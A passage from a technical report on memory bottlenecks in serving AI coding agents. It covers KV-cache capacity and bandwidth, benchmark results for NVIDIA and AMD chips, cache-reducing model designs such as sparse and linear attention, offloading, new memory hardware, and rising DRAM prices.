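The length of the waits between answers determines whether memory capacity runs out before bandwidth. On the same rack, capacity ran out first only if fewer than about a third of the sessions in memory were generating text. An average answer of 970 tokens takes 28 seconds at 35 tokens a second. A lognormal curve fitted to the recorded waits has an average of about 38 seconds, or 24 if waits are capped at five minutes. Sessions would then be generating text 40–55% of the time, and bandwidth would run out slightly before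 capacity. A few long waits account for most of the average, so a different group of users could easily reverse that order. Speculative decoding would also make capacity run out first.

The sessions come from heavy users at a single company. Quilici and colleagues consider them fairly representative because so much coding work goes through Claude Code, but they note that Claude Code adds much more of its own text to the context than some rival programs do. They also had to estimate part of the input because the AI companies encrypt their models' reasoning and add instructions that customers can't see.

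### Replaying the sessions on different chips

AgentX, the benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from these recordings, keeps a chosen number of sessions running against a server. It reproduces the recorded request lengths, waits, subagents and pattern of repeated text. To protect the staff's privacy, SemiAnalysis replaced each block of 64 tokens with a code, and the replay software fills the blocks with synthetic text. Testers raise the number of sessions step by step and measure total output, the speed each user gets and the wait for the first token.

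Each session starts between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, so that the server already holds some caches when measurement begins. A unique marker at the start of each replay stops the server from reusing a cache from an earlier replay of the same session. In August 2026, a test lasted an hour and cut long waits to five minutes, which is how long Anthropic keeps a cache by default. SemiAnalysis now lists a default of 30 minutes and shortens waits only when all sessions are idle at once.

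The clearest evidence on memory capacity comes from two servers with eight NVIDIA chips each, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. One server had B200s and the other had B300s, which are close relatives of the GB300 and have about 50% more HBM than the B200. Both could also store caches in 3 TB of ordinary DRAM.

| | B200 server | B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at once | 196 | 384 |
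| Cached tokens that fit in HBM | 22 million | 43 million |
| Share of input found in HBM | 73% | 91% |
| Share of input found in DRAM | nearly 20% | 1.4% |
| Share left for prefill | about 7% | about 8% |

The B300 server had room for twice as many cached tokens because both servers first have to store the same weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up about 800 GB, leaving roughly 640 GB on the B200 server and 1,420 GB on the B300 server.

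The B200 server ran out of HBM for its caches, but it recomputed hardly any more of them, because most of those missing from HBM were in DRAM. Quilici and colleagues found that the two servers performed quite similarly relative to the cost of owning and running them, though the B300 could reach somewhat higher throughput. In this test, a shortage of HBM lowered efficiency slightly but was far from a hard limit. The comparison is imperfect because both servers had room for about 112,000 tokens per session, yet much less of the B200's input was in HBM. This may be because a smaller store has less spare room when several sessions grow at the same time.

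Older chips performed worse. The H200 could serve DeepSeek V4 Pro to a few users at a competitive cost, but it had too little HBM for high throughput, and fetching caches from DRAM caused unreasonable delays as the number of users grew. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is too large even for a B200 server. Its weights take up about 1.4 TB at 4 bits, nearly all of the server's 1.44 TB of HBM, so operators have to spread the model over more chips.

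SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* compares five types of chip on AgentX at a speed of 50 tokens a second per user.

| Chip | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, in a 72-chip rack | 8,047 | $0.08 |
| B300 | 6,083 | $0.10 |
| GB200, in a 72-chip rack | 4,579 | $0.11 |
| B200 | 3,976 | $0.12 |
| AMD MI355X | 1,622 | $0.26 |

The token counts almost certainly include input, most of it read from the cache, because counts of output alone would mean that each GB300 was generating text for 160 users at once.

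The GB300 handled 76% more tokens than the GB200, although both have the same memory bandwidth. The GB300 has about 54% more memory and 50% faster 4-bit arithmetic, so the gain must come from these differences or from software. This is evidence that bandwidth isn't the only limit on agent work, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from memory capacity and how much from faster arithmetic.

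The ranking of the other chips is less certain. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, also for Kimi K3 at 50 tokens a second, lists the MI355X at under $0.05 per million tokens, which is less than a fifth of the cost above and 39% cheaper than the B200. It also lists the B300 as 40% more expensive than the B200, not cheaper as above. The two pages may use results from different weeks or different software. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, AMD hardware running AMD's own software also beats the GB300 rack on performance per dollar when requests take 40 to 60 seconds, while H200s can barely serve the model.

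Software can also waste memory that the chips have. In one test of the model MiniMax M3 on GB200s, the server reused only 28.8% of the input from its cache, when it could have reused 96%. Each chip kept its own caches, and the software sent sessions to chips that didn't have theirs, so a session of 300,000 tokens had to repeat prefill from the beginning. AMD's engineers had a similar problem with DeepSeek V4. Their software found most of the matching caches but discarded them because a small piece of other data was missing. Keeping that data increased the share of input reused, from 5.6% to 96.45%.

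Judged only by the rate of recomputation, both cases would look like a severe lack of memory. The order in which a server does its work also matters a great deal. Output rose by 141% on the same chips when the inference program SGLang was made to alternate between prefill and decode, so that new prompts no longer held up text already being generated. But the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

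### Counting agents per chip and per megawatt

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, built a benchmark with shorter sessions. Three open models produced the sessions by fixing problems in public code repositories, according to the company's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Requests range from about 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens and average about 27,000. Waits for tools range from under 0.1 seconds to 5 seconds, with a median of about one second. The 500 sessions that hardware makers receive for tuning contain 18,997 requests, or about 38 per session, compared with about 400 per session in SemiAnalysis' collection.

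Each test runs at several fixed numbers of agents. At each level, it continues until every agent has completed at least three sessions and the system has spent at least ten minutes at a steady load. Artificial Analysis now publishes a curve of total throughput against the speed of individual requests. By default, the curve uses the speed that three-quarters of requests exceed.

At launch, Artificial Analysis led with the number of agents per megawatt, on the grounds that power was the scarce resource. NVIDIA used this measure to claim that a GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many agents as H200s do. The table behind the claim covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 30 tokens a second:

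| | GB300 rack | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |

The two rows imply that a GB300 used about 940 watts and an H200 about 540. Artificial Analysis measures only the power used by the processor and its HBM. A megawatt of data-centre power would therefore serve fewer agents than these rows indicate, because the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling also need electricity.

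Memory specifications explain only part of the 41-fold difference. A GB300 has 1.7 times the memory bandwidth of an H200 and twice the capacity. It has an even larger advantage in space for caches, because a GB300 rack can spread one copy of the model over 72 chips, while an H200 server has to fit it on eight. If both store the weights in 4 bits, an H200 has about 41 GB left for caches and a GB300 has about 267 GB, or 6.5 times as much. The rest of the difference has to come from faster links between chips, better software, and 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks.

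Results like these also depend heavily on the target speed. Near an old chip's top speed, the chip can serve almost no users, so any newer chip looks far better. NVIDIA claims from AgentX results that GB300 racks deliver up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of H200s on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. It also claims that Vera Rubin, the next generation, delivers up to 30 times as much as the GB300 at 160 tokens a second per user. These advantages are real for customers who need such speeds, but they are a poor guide to the average improvement. Sources also report different speed targets for AA-AgentPerf. NVIDIA lists 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second, while Forkast, a news site, gives a range from 20 to 180.

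### Epoch's index of agent capacity

In November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on the same agent workload without testing each one. It uses a model to estimate how many requests a chip can serve at once, based on the chip's arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, links to other chips and supported number formats. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year", 2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones for the chip to process.

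By this measure, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200. That is more than the 2.5-fold difference in 8-bit arithmetic but less than most of the ratios NVIDIA measured. The VR200, from the Vera Rubin generation, has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

Epoch AI combined the index with its estimates of chip sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the agent capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew by a factor of 4.6 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300, made up about 73% of agent capacity by mid-2026 but only 50% of peak arithmetic. Per unit of peak 8-bit arithmetic, Blackwell chips therefore had about 2.7 times the agent capacity of other chips.

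Hardware capacity for agents grew much faster than 8-bit arithmetic capacity between 2025 and 2026. It should have grown more slowly if memory had been holding it back, so this is good evidence that memory was not becoming a tighter limit during that year. But the comparison understates the growth in arithmetic, because it leaves out 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips do two to three times as fast as 8-bit. Counting each chip at its fastest format would raise the 2026 total by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and the 2025 total by less, since fewer Blackwell chips were in use then. Arithmetic capacity would then have grown by a factor of 2.6 to 5.2, perhaps close to the growth in agent capacity.

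The index's workload also puts more weight on memory than the average recorded session does. Its context is about as long as those in the longest tenth of requests in the DeepSeek V4 runs, and its 1,000 new tokens are well below the 5,000 to 10,000 estimated above. For sessions with more prefill, capacity probably grew by less than 4.6 times.

Epoch AI checked the model against Kimi K3 on the GB300, and measured throughput was about half the prediction. Some shortfall is unsurprising because the index doesn't account for software maturity, and Epoch's May 2026 throughput model needed a larger correction. If the model overestimates every chip by the same factor, the estimate of total capacity would halve but its growth rate wouldn't change. If the shortfall is larger for newer chips, because engineers have had less time to write software for them, capacity grew more slowly than the index implies.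 NVIDIA's GB300 has a large measured advantage over the H200, which makes a larger shortfall less likely for that chip, but the VR200 is too new for much comparison.

Epoch expects growth in total agent capacity to slow, partly because the capacity added by new chips is growing more slowly than the total. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If that trend continued, growth in the total would fall towards 3.3 times a year.

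The other reason is that the change from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. It brought more memory, a new number format and a much larger group of closely linked chips at the same time. The GB300 already had the last two, so a rack of VR200s has less left to gain. Its 2.2-fold gain is close to the increase in 4-bit arithmetic speed and a little below the increase in bandwidth.

### Closed models, long waits and host processors

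All these tests use open models, because nobody outside the companies can install Claude or GPT on a test server. Quilici and colleagues treat Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe have a similar number of weights. Even if they are right, the cache per token could differ several-fold between two models of the same size, as it does between models with grouped-query attention and those with latent attention. A closed model with a large cache per token would reach the limits on memory capacity and bandwidth much sooner.

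Sessions with long waits hardly appear in the results. The longest wait in AA-AgentPerf is five seconds, so it provides little evidence about an agent that spends an hour on a simulation or pauses overnight for its user's approval. AgentX includes longer waits, but it doesn't yet allow servers to store caches on flash drives, which would be the natural place to keep them during such waits. Commercial services don't publish how often they delete and recompute these caches.

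Both benchmarks also replace tool calls with fixed delays, so a slow host CPU, which would normally run the tools, doesn't affect the waits. The CPU can also add delay before a tool runs. One inference program used to convert the entire conversation into tokens again at every turn, which took 185 milliseconds on average. Converting only the new part cut this to 11 milliseconds.

Tom's Hardware's *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* says there is no solid, repeatable test of how well CPUs handle agents. The cloud company DeepInfra (2026) tested CPUs with its own production agent, using hardware that NVIDIA supplied early. NVIDIA's Vera CPU kept up with 256 agents, compared with 160 to 192 for its competitors on equal shares of a processor. DeepInfra is an NVIDIA partner and tested only one agent, but its result suggests that the number of agents a CPU can handle varies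 less between current products than the number a GPU can serve.

Capacity may grow quickly and still fall short of demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing power soon, particularly for agents with long contexts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at customer prices, had been doubling roughly every month. These researchers are a small group with unusual access, and such growth can't last for long. But agent capacity that grows 4.6-fold a year doubles only about every five and a half months, so demand could grow faster than capacity even as each new chip serves many more agents than the last.

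## Tests of methods that need less memory

To serve more agents without buying better chips, developers can design models that need a smaller KV cache, and operators can move caches somewhere cheaper than HBM. The largest savings so far have come from model design. DeepSeek's cache shrank from about 389 KB per token in its first model to 890 bytes in one it released in September 2026. It is less clear how much accuracy models lose on long tasks as a result, because most of the evidence comes from the companies that made the changes, and some of it conflicts.

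### Sparse attention

A model with sparse attention first runs a quick scoring step to find the earlier tokens that seem most relevant to each new token. It then compares the new token with only those, rather than with every earlier token, which saves memory bandwidth and arithmetic. This doesn't save memory capacity by itself, because the server has to keep the whole cache in case the next token needs a different selection.

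DeepSeek's recent models also save memory capacity by merging tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with two kinds of attention layer. One kind merges a few tokens into each cache entry and selects the most relevant entries. The other merges more tokens into each entry but reads every entry. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and 27% as much arithmetic per token.

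DeepSeek's next model, V4.1-Flash, goes further by sharing caches between layers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), only 4 of its 40 layers create a long-range cache of their own, and most of the others reuse one of those four. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers for attention and 128 for the scoring step. At 4 bits per number, plus some shared scaling factors, these take up 288 and 68 bytes, so the cache needs

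2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token.

Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens in full, but this part doesn't grow with the context. The cache for a million tokens takes up about 0.9 GB, compared with 35 GB in Kimi K2.6. The HBM of a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 Kimi caches of 128,000 tokens. It could hold more than 100,000 of this model's caches of the same length, though the rack might run out of computing power or network capacity first.

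Selection then reduces how much of the cache the chips have to read. At a million tokens, the chips read all 170 MB of scoring numbers for each new token, but only 512 of the full entries in each layer. By these figures, they read about 180 MB per token, or a fifth of the cache.

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash, whose cache is four times as large per token. V4.1-Flash also has almost twice as many weights (552 billion against 284 billion) and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller cache. It is still evidence that a capable model can work with a very small cache. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks, which could be due to its size, its attention or both.

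### Hybrids with linear attention

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table of numbers called the state. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the model looks up the value the state currently gives for the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes the difference into the state. Older content fades at a separate rate for each row.

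Linear attention saves both memory capacity and bandwidth because its state takes up the same space after a million tokens as after a thousand. But a fixed-size state can't hold an exact record of an ever longer text, so developers build hybrids that keep ordinary attention in some layers. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that those layers preserve the model's ability to retrieve details from its context.

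The best controlled test comes from Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It compared a hybrid that uses 3 billion of its 48 billion weights per token with a model trained by the same recipe that used latent attention throughout. The hybrid did better on every task tested, needed up to 75% less cache and decoded up to six times as fast at a million tokens. The cache shrinks by up to 75% because three of every four layers have no growing cache. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the team chose this ratio because it gave the best trade-off between efficiency and accuracy in their experiments.

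Moonshot then used nearly the same ratio in Kimi K3, which has 69 linear layers and 24 with latent attention. According to SGLang, the cache takes about 27 KB per token on each GPU, or 27 GB for a million tokens, plus a fixed state of 54 MB. With latent attention in all 93 layers, a million tokens would need 105 GB, so linear attention reduces the cache by a factor of only about four. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* calculates a factor of about 107, but it compares K3 with a model that doesn't use latent attention.

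MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had a worse experience with hybrids. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced its M1 model, a hybrid that accepts a million tokens, but MiniMax returned to full attention for its next model, M2. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* says that its small hybrids matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but that at a larger scale the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, in which a model must connect several separate facts. This is worrying because long agent tasks need this kind of reasoning. It is also a reason to distrust reports of "no loss" that rest on standard benchmarks.

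The two companies used different forms of linear attention, and the form can affect a model's scores. The AliceAI team replaced Gated DeltaNet, another recent form, with Kimi Delta Attention in models with 5 to 15 billion weights. Scores rose by 5 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 2 to 6 points in mathematics. MiniMax's problem may therefore not apply to newer hybrids. But MiniMax saw the problem only in a large model, and Zhang and colleagues tested a fairly small one. Moonshot built K3 as a hybrid with 2.8 trillion weights, which suggests that it didn't find a serious problem at that scale, though a product choice is weaker evidence than a published comparison.

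MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that M3 uses sparse attention and that the company claimed responses up to 15.6 times as fast.

Sparse and linear attention can also be combined. The full-attention layers in a hybrid model still account for the resources it needs to handle long contexts, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). The paper proposes limiting those layers to a small selection of earlier tokens, without retraining the model.

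### Fewer bits per cached number

Quantizing the cache means storing its keys and values in fewer bits, which saves both capacity and bandwidth. This is harder when a few numbers are far larger than the rest. Patel and Singh report that in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, some intermediate results are around a hundred times larger than typical ones. If all the numbers share one scale, rounding to 8 bits wipes out much of the detail in the small ones.

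DeepSeek's 4-bit cache deals with this by giving each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. The model also normalizes each list of 512 numbers before storing it, so none can exceed about √512 ≈ 22.6, far below the format's maximum of 2,688.

DeepSeek introduced the rounding during the later stages of training so the model could adapt to it. The cache takes nearly half as much space as V4's 8-bit version, in HBM and on flash, and DeepSeek describes the loss of quality as marginal. DeepSeek kept the most recent 128 tokens at 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding. Operators who quantize the cache of a finished model do so without this training, so their loss of quality is likely to be larger at the same number of bits.

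### Dropping or summarizing old context

Eviction deletes the cached keys and values of tokens that seem unlikely to matter again, such as those that have recently received little attention. It saves capacity and bandwidth in proportion to what it deletes. It is riskier than sparse attention, which can ignore a token at one step and select it at the next, because the server must recompute an evicted token's keys and values before the model can use them again. An agent may need an instruction that it received at the start of a session and hasn't used for hours, and a rule based on recent attention could easily evict it.

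Agent programs more often summarize, or compact, their context. The model summarizes its work so far, and the session continues from that summary and perhaps the latest messages. NVIDIA's *Building for the Rising Complexity of Agentic Systems with Extreme Co-Design* (2026) lists compaction among the techniques that keep sessions of more than 150,000 tokens affordable.

Compaction can save a lot of memory. If an agent running on Kimi K2.6 compacts 150,000 tokens to 10,000, its cache shrinks from 5.3 GB to 0.35 GB, and every later step reads less data. At 35 tokens a second, writing a 5,000-token summary takes almost two and a half minutes, and the server then has to run prefill on the new, shorter context. This adds little time to a session that lasts for hours.

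How much quality an agent loses from compaction depends on what it can recover. A coding agent can reopen a file that its summary left out, but it can't easily recover why it rejected an approach three hours earlier. Average scores on short tasks wouldn't show this loss. A better test would be to run the same agent with and without compaction on long tasks that depend on an early detail.

### Moving caches out of HBM between turns

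Offloading keeps the whole cache but moves it to the server's DRAM or to flash while a session is idle. The cache is restored unchanged, so no accuracy is lost. Offloading saves HBM capacity but does not reduce the bandwidth needed during decode. Patel and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which caches in current use stay in HBM, less active ones go to DRAM and rarely used ones go to flash.

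Whether offloading pays depends on how long the cache takes to reload compared with how long it would take to compute again. Kimi K2.6's cache for 128,000 tokens is about 4.5 GB. Over a 64 GB/s link to the server's DRAM, like the H100's, reloading it takes

4.5 GB ÷ 64 GB/s ≈ 0.07 seconds.

By Epoch AI's formulas, recomputing the same cache takes 24 to 41 quadrillion operations, depending on how one counts the comparisons between tokens. The table below compares the options, assuming that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed during recomputation.

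| How the server restores the cache | Speed of the link | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From the HBM of another B200 | 900 GB/s | 0.005 seconds |
| From the server's DRAM | 64 GB/s | 0.07 seconds |
| From one flash card | 4 GB/s | 1.1 seconds |
| Recomputing on a whole GB200 rack | – | 0.09–0.16 seconds |
| Recomputing on eight H100s | – | 2.4–4 seconds |

The first row uses 1.8 TB/s for the B200's links, which is the total for both directions. The figure comes from *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025).

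The GB200 rack can recompute a cache nearly as fast as the DRAM link can reload it only because all 72 chips work on a single cache. If every chip has a 64 GB/s link, the rack could reload about 1,000 caches a second but recompute only 6 to 11. Longer contexts favour reloading even more, because prefill arithmetic grows faster than the cache's size.

The links could easily handle offloading during agents' tool calls. In the recorded coding sessions, answers took an estimated 28 seconds on average and waits for tools took 38. At those averages, a rack with enough bandwidth for 990 active sessions could serve about 2,300 in total. If it offloaded each session's cache at every wait, it would reload about 36 caches a second, using under 4% of the links' capacity.

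In SemiAnalysis' tests, offloading caches to DRAM worked well on B200s but caused long delays on H200s with many users. Offloading also shifts the capacity problem to DRAM, where 1,000 waiting Kimi caches take up 4.5 TB.

Compression and offloading work better together. V4.1-Flash's cache for 128,000 tokens is 0.11 GB, so a single flash card can reload it in about 0.03 seconds. A 4 TB card can hold about 36,000 of these caches, compared with 900 of Kimi's. DeepSeek keeps long-range caches on flash for at least 72 hours, so a user can return to a session two days later without a full prefill.

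DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash no longer keeps the recent-token part of the cache in flash storage. That part made up nearly half of V4's stored cache but was useful only for minutes. If it has expired, the server would have to reprocess 40 × 128 = 5,120 tokens to restore it exactly. DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 tokens and accepts an approximate result, which it says has a negligible effect on quality. This brings V4.1-Flash's stored cache down to about an eighth of V4-Flash's.

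### Separate machines for prefill and decode

An operator can run prefill on one group of chips and decode on another, sending each finished cache across the network. This stops long prompts from interrupting text generation for other users and lets the operator choose different hardware for each stage, but it doesn't shrink the cache or reduce how often the chips read it. Patel and Singh cite two systems, Splitwise and DistServe, that substantially increased throughput per GPU this way, and say the method is now common in production. DeepSeek uses it for V4.1-Flash, with a third group of machines for images.

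An operator who runs prefill and decode on separate chips loses the benefit of chunked prefill, so the arithmetic units of a decode-only chip are often idle. Splitting the stages therefore helps most when interruptions are the main problem, or when the operator has cheaper chips with less HBM that can do the prefill.

The caches also have to travel over the network, so designs with smaller caches make it easier to place the two groups far apart. *KVBuffer* cites a system that runs prefill for hybrid models in a different cluster.

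DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also nearly halves the arithmetic in prefill. Most prompt tokens pass through only the first 20 layers, and the remaining layers derive their long-range cache from the output of those 20.

### Faster HBM and chips that use SRAM

NVIDIA's Rubin generation uses HBM4, which adds both bandwidth and capacity. With 22 TB/s per chip, a rack of 72 could read about 2,900 Kimi caches of 128,000 tokens fast enough to generate 35 tokens a second from each. That is about three times the 990 possible on a GB200 rack, which is one generation older, assuming both racks reach 30% of peak bandwidth.

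Taller stacks would add capacity. Patel and colleagues report that the industry raised the permitted height from 720 to 775 micrometres, which makes room for 16 layers of DRAM. Each added layer can introduce a defect. If 99% of bonds succeed, about 92% of eight-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks work. Rubin Ultra, a later NVIDIA chip, should have 1,024 GB of HBM4E.

Some customers also plan to customize the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of each stack. For example, they could move the memory controller there, freeing space on the processor for other circuits. Patel and colleagues mention OpenAI, NVIDIA and AMD in connection with custom HBM.

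SRAM chips already on sale offer far more bandwidth but very little capacity. Patel and Singh report that each Groq chip has about 230 MB of SRAM and 80 TB/s of bandwidth. Serving Llama 3 70B takes 576 of these chips in nine racks, and each user gets about 300 tokens a second. They describe this as roughly ten times the speed of an H100. Groq's advantage over the fastest NVIDIA services in 2024 was much smaller. The 576 chips hold 132 GB in total. If the weights and cache are both stored at 8 bits, the weights leave about 62 GB for the cache, which is too little for three contexts of 128,000 tokens.

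Cerebras makes a similar trade with a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, which has 44 GB of SRAM and 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth. Kundu and colleagues estimate its price at $2.5 million, compared with $0.5 million for a server with eight B200s. At those prices, the Cerebras chip provides about 66 times as much bandwidth per dollar as the B200 server but only 1/170 as much fast memory.

Big customers evidently value the speed. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028 for more than $10 billion. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion and now lists a Groq chip as part of its Vera Rubin platform. SRAM chips suit users who will pay for fast answers, but they aren't a cheap way to store thousands of long sessions.

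### Processing in memory, CXL and flash

Processing in memory puts simple arithmetic units next to the DRAM cells, so data doesn't have to leave the memory chip. Samsung's version has about 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth inside the stack and 1.2 TB/s outside it. It is meant for attention, where batching doesn't help. AttAcc, a research design that moves attention into memory, ran a model with 175 billion weights up to 2.8 times as fast as a conventional system with the same memory capacity.

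Newer models are a worse match for this hardware because they do more arithmetic on each byte they read. SK Hynix's chip can do one trillion operations a second and read one trillion bytes a second, or one operation per byte. The original form of attention, which GPT-3 uses, needs about the same ratio. Llama 3 70B does about 8 operations per byte of cache, so the chip would reach its arithmetic limit while using only about an eighth of its bandwidth. Kimi K2.6, which uses latent attention, does about 242. The arithmetic units also take up space that could have held more memory.

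CXL is a standard that lets a processor use memory outside its own server board and lets several servers share a pool of it. It adds capacity, but its connections are far slower than HBM. Producing 35 tokens a second in one 128,000-token Kimi session requires reading the cache at about 158 GB/s, more than twice what a 64 GB/s link could carry. CXL memory is therefore reasonable for storing caches between uses but poorly suited to active ones.

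High-bandwidth flash would stack flash chips beside the processor, much as HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson suggest that it could offer about ten times HBM's capacity at similar bandwidth. It would still have flash's long delays and limited number of writes. It suits weights well because they rarely change and are read in an order known in advance. It suits active caches less well because every new token adds to them.

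| Hardware | What it mainly adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | Bandwidth and capacity | In Rubin, with no sales booked by July 2026 |
| Custom base dies | Space on the processor | Planned |
| Groq and Cerebras chips | Bandwidth | On sale |
| Samsung's and SK Hynix's processing in memory | Bandwidth | Working chips and prototypes |
| CXL memory | Capacity | Available for expansion and pooling |
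| Qualcomm's AI250, with processing near memory | Bandwidth | Announced for 2027 |
| High-bandwidth flash | Capacity | Proposed |

### Whether longer contexts use up the savings

Patel and colleagues expect developers to fill whatever memory they get. They call this a "memory-Parkinson" effect, after Parkinson's law, the rule that work expands to fill the time available. When chips gain HBM, developers build larger models with longer contexts, and memory soon becomes the bottleneck again.

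Maximum context lengths have grown. MiniMax's M1 accepted a million tokens in June 2025, eight times as many as DeepSeek's R1 from that January. DeepSeek reached a million with V4 in 2026, so its maximum grew about fourfold a year. But MiniMax's M2 accepts only 196,608 tokens, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Maximum lengths also don't measure how much context people use. SemiAnalysis recorded an average of 180,000 tokens per request, but one set of recordings isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

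The cache for one full context went in opposite directions at DeepSeek and Moonshot:

| Model | Longest context, in tokens | Cache per token | Cache for one full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 128,000 | 70 KB | 9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,000,000 | 0.89 KB | 0.9 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 256,000 | 70 KB | 18 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 1,000,000 | 27 KB | 27 GB |

The table assumes 16-bit caches for every model except V4.1-Flash. Moonshot reduced the memory needed per token but lengthened the context so much that a full context now takes more memory, as Patel and colleagues would predict. DeepSeek's context grew eightfold, but a full context now takes a tenth as much memory as before.

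DeepSeek used some of the saved memory for a larger model. At 4 bits per weight, V4.1-Flash's weights take up 134 GB more than V4-Flash's. Its smaller cache saves about 0.34 GB per 128,000-token session, so a group of chips that holds one copy of the model needs less total memory than it would with V4-Flash only if it stores more than about 390 such sessions. Large operators can easily reach that number, but a small company running its own server may not.

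The savings may also be hard to repeat. Those from shorter number formats will run out first, but they account for a factor of only about 3.6 in DeepSeek's 437-fold reduction. The rest came from cutting the numbers stored per token from about 195,000 to 1,600, which can't continue indefinitely either. A successor to V4.1-Flash that kept a cache in just one layer, with one entry for every two tokens, would need 178 bytes per token, a fifth of the present amount. Going further would mean merging more tokens into each entry, which makes exact details harder to recover.

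Even if the savings stop, the past ones already make a hard limit on context length unlikely. The argument that agents will use up the savings is stronger as a claim about cost. Each session needs its own cache, so the total memory needed for caches grows with the number of agents. DeepSeek's cache per token has shrunk roughly ninefold a year. If the number of sessions grows faster than that, operators will need more memory for caches every year, even though each agent needs less.

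## Memory prices since 2025 and the forecasts made of them

On average, DRAM cost about 4.5 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. HBM prices rose much less because makers sell it under yearly contracts, but the prices being negotiated for 2027 are roughly double those of 2026. Flash prices also rose steeply but have since begun to fall. By a rough calculation, higher HBM and DRAM prices would add about 13% to the cost of an AI data centre, or much more if chip makers raise their own prices in proportion.

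### Ordinary DRAM

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers, usually once a quarter. Spot prices are what traders and smaller buyers pay on a given day. Contract prices matter more for AI companies, which buy in bulk.

The table shows TrendForce's figures for the quarter-on-quarter change in contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM). The last column shows the revenue of all DRAM makers, including revenue from HBM.

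| Quarter | Earlier forecast | Later figure | DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | – | – | $41 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 8–13% | 45–50% | $54 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | – | $155 billion |
| Q3 2026 | – | – | $193 billion |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | – | – |

For the last quarter of 2025, TrendForce had already raised its forecast for the increase in DRAM prices once, to 18–23%, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports that prices rose by more than twice that. In early January, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce later raised that forecast to 90–95%, with more than 100% for PC memory and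 about 90% for server memory, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse*.

The 90–95% figure is still a forecast, but the revenue figures support it. TrendForce expected DRAM and HBM prices together to rise 80–85% in that quarter, with little growth in shipments, and revenue rose by about 81%. This comparison mixes data from two market-research companies, because the $97 billion comes from Counterpoint. The $155 billion is calculated from TrendForce's growth rate for the following quarter.

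With the midpoints for the three quarters to June 2026, prices multiplied by

1.475 × 1.925 × 1.605 ≈ 4.6.

The last factor comes from the 58–63% forecast that Hart (2026) reports in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*. The result is close to the Bloomberg figures that Knight cites in *NAND contract prices surge over 600% since September 2025, DRAM up ~400%*. In those figures, DRAM contract prices were nearly 400% higher in May 2026 than in September 2025, or almost five times as high.

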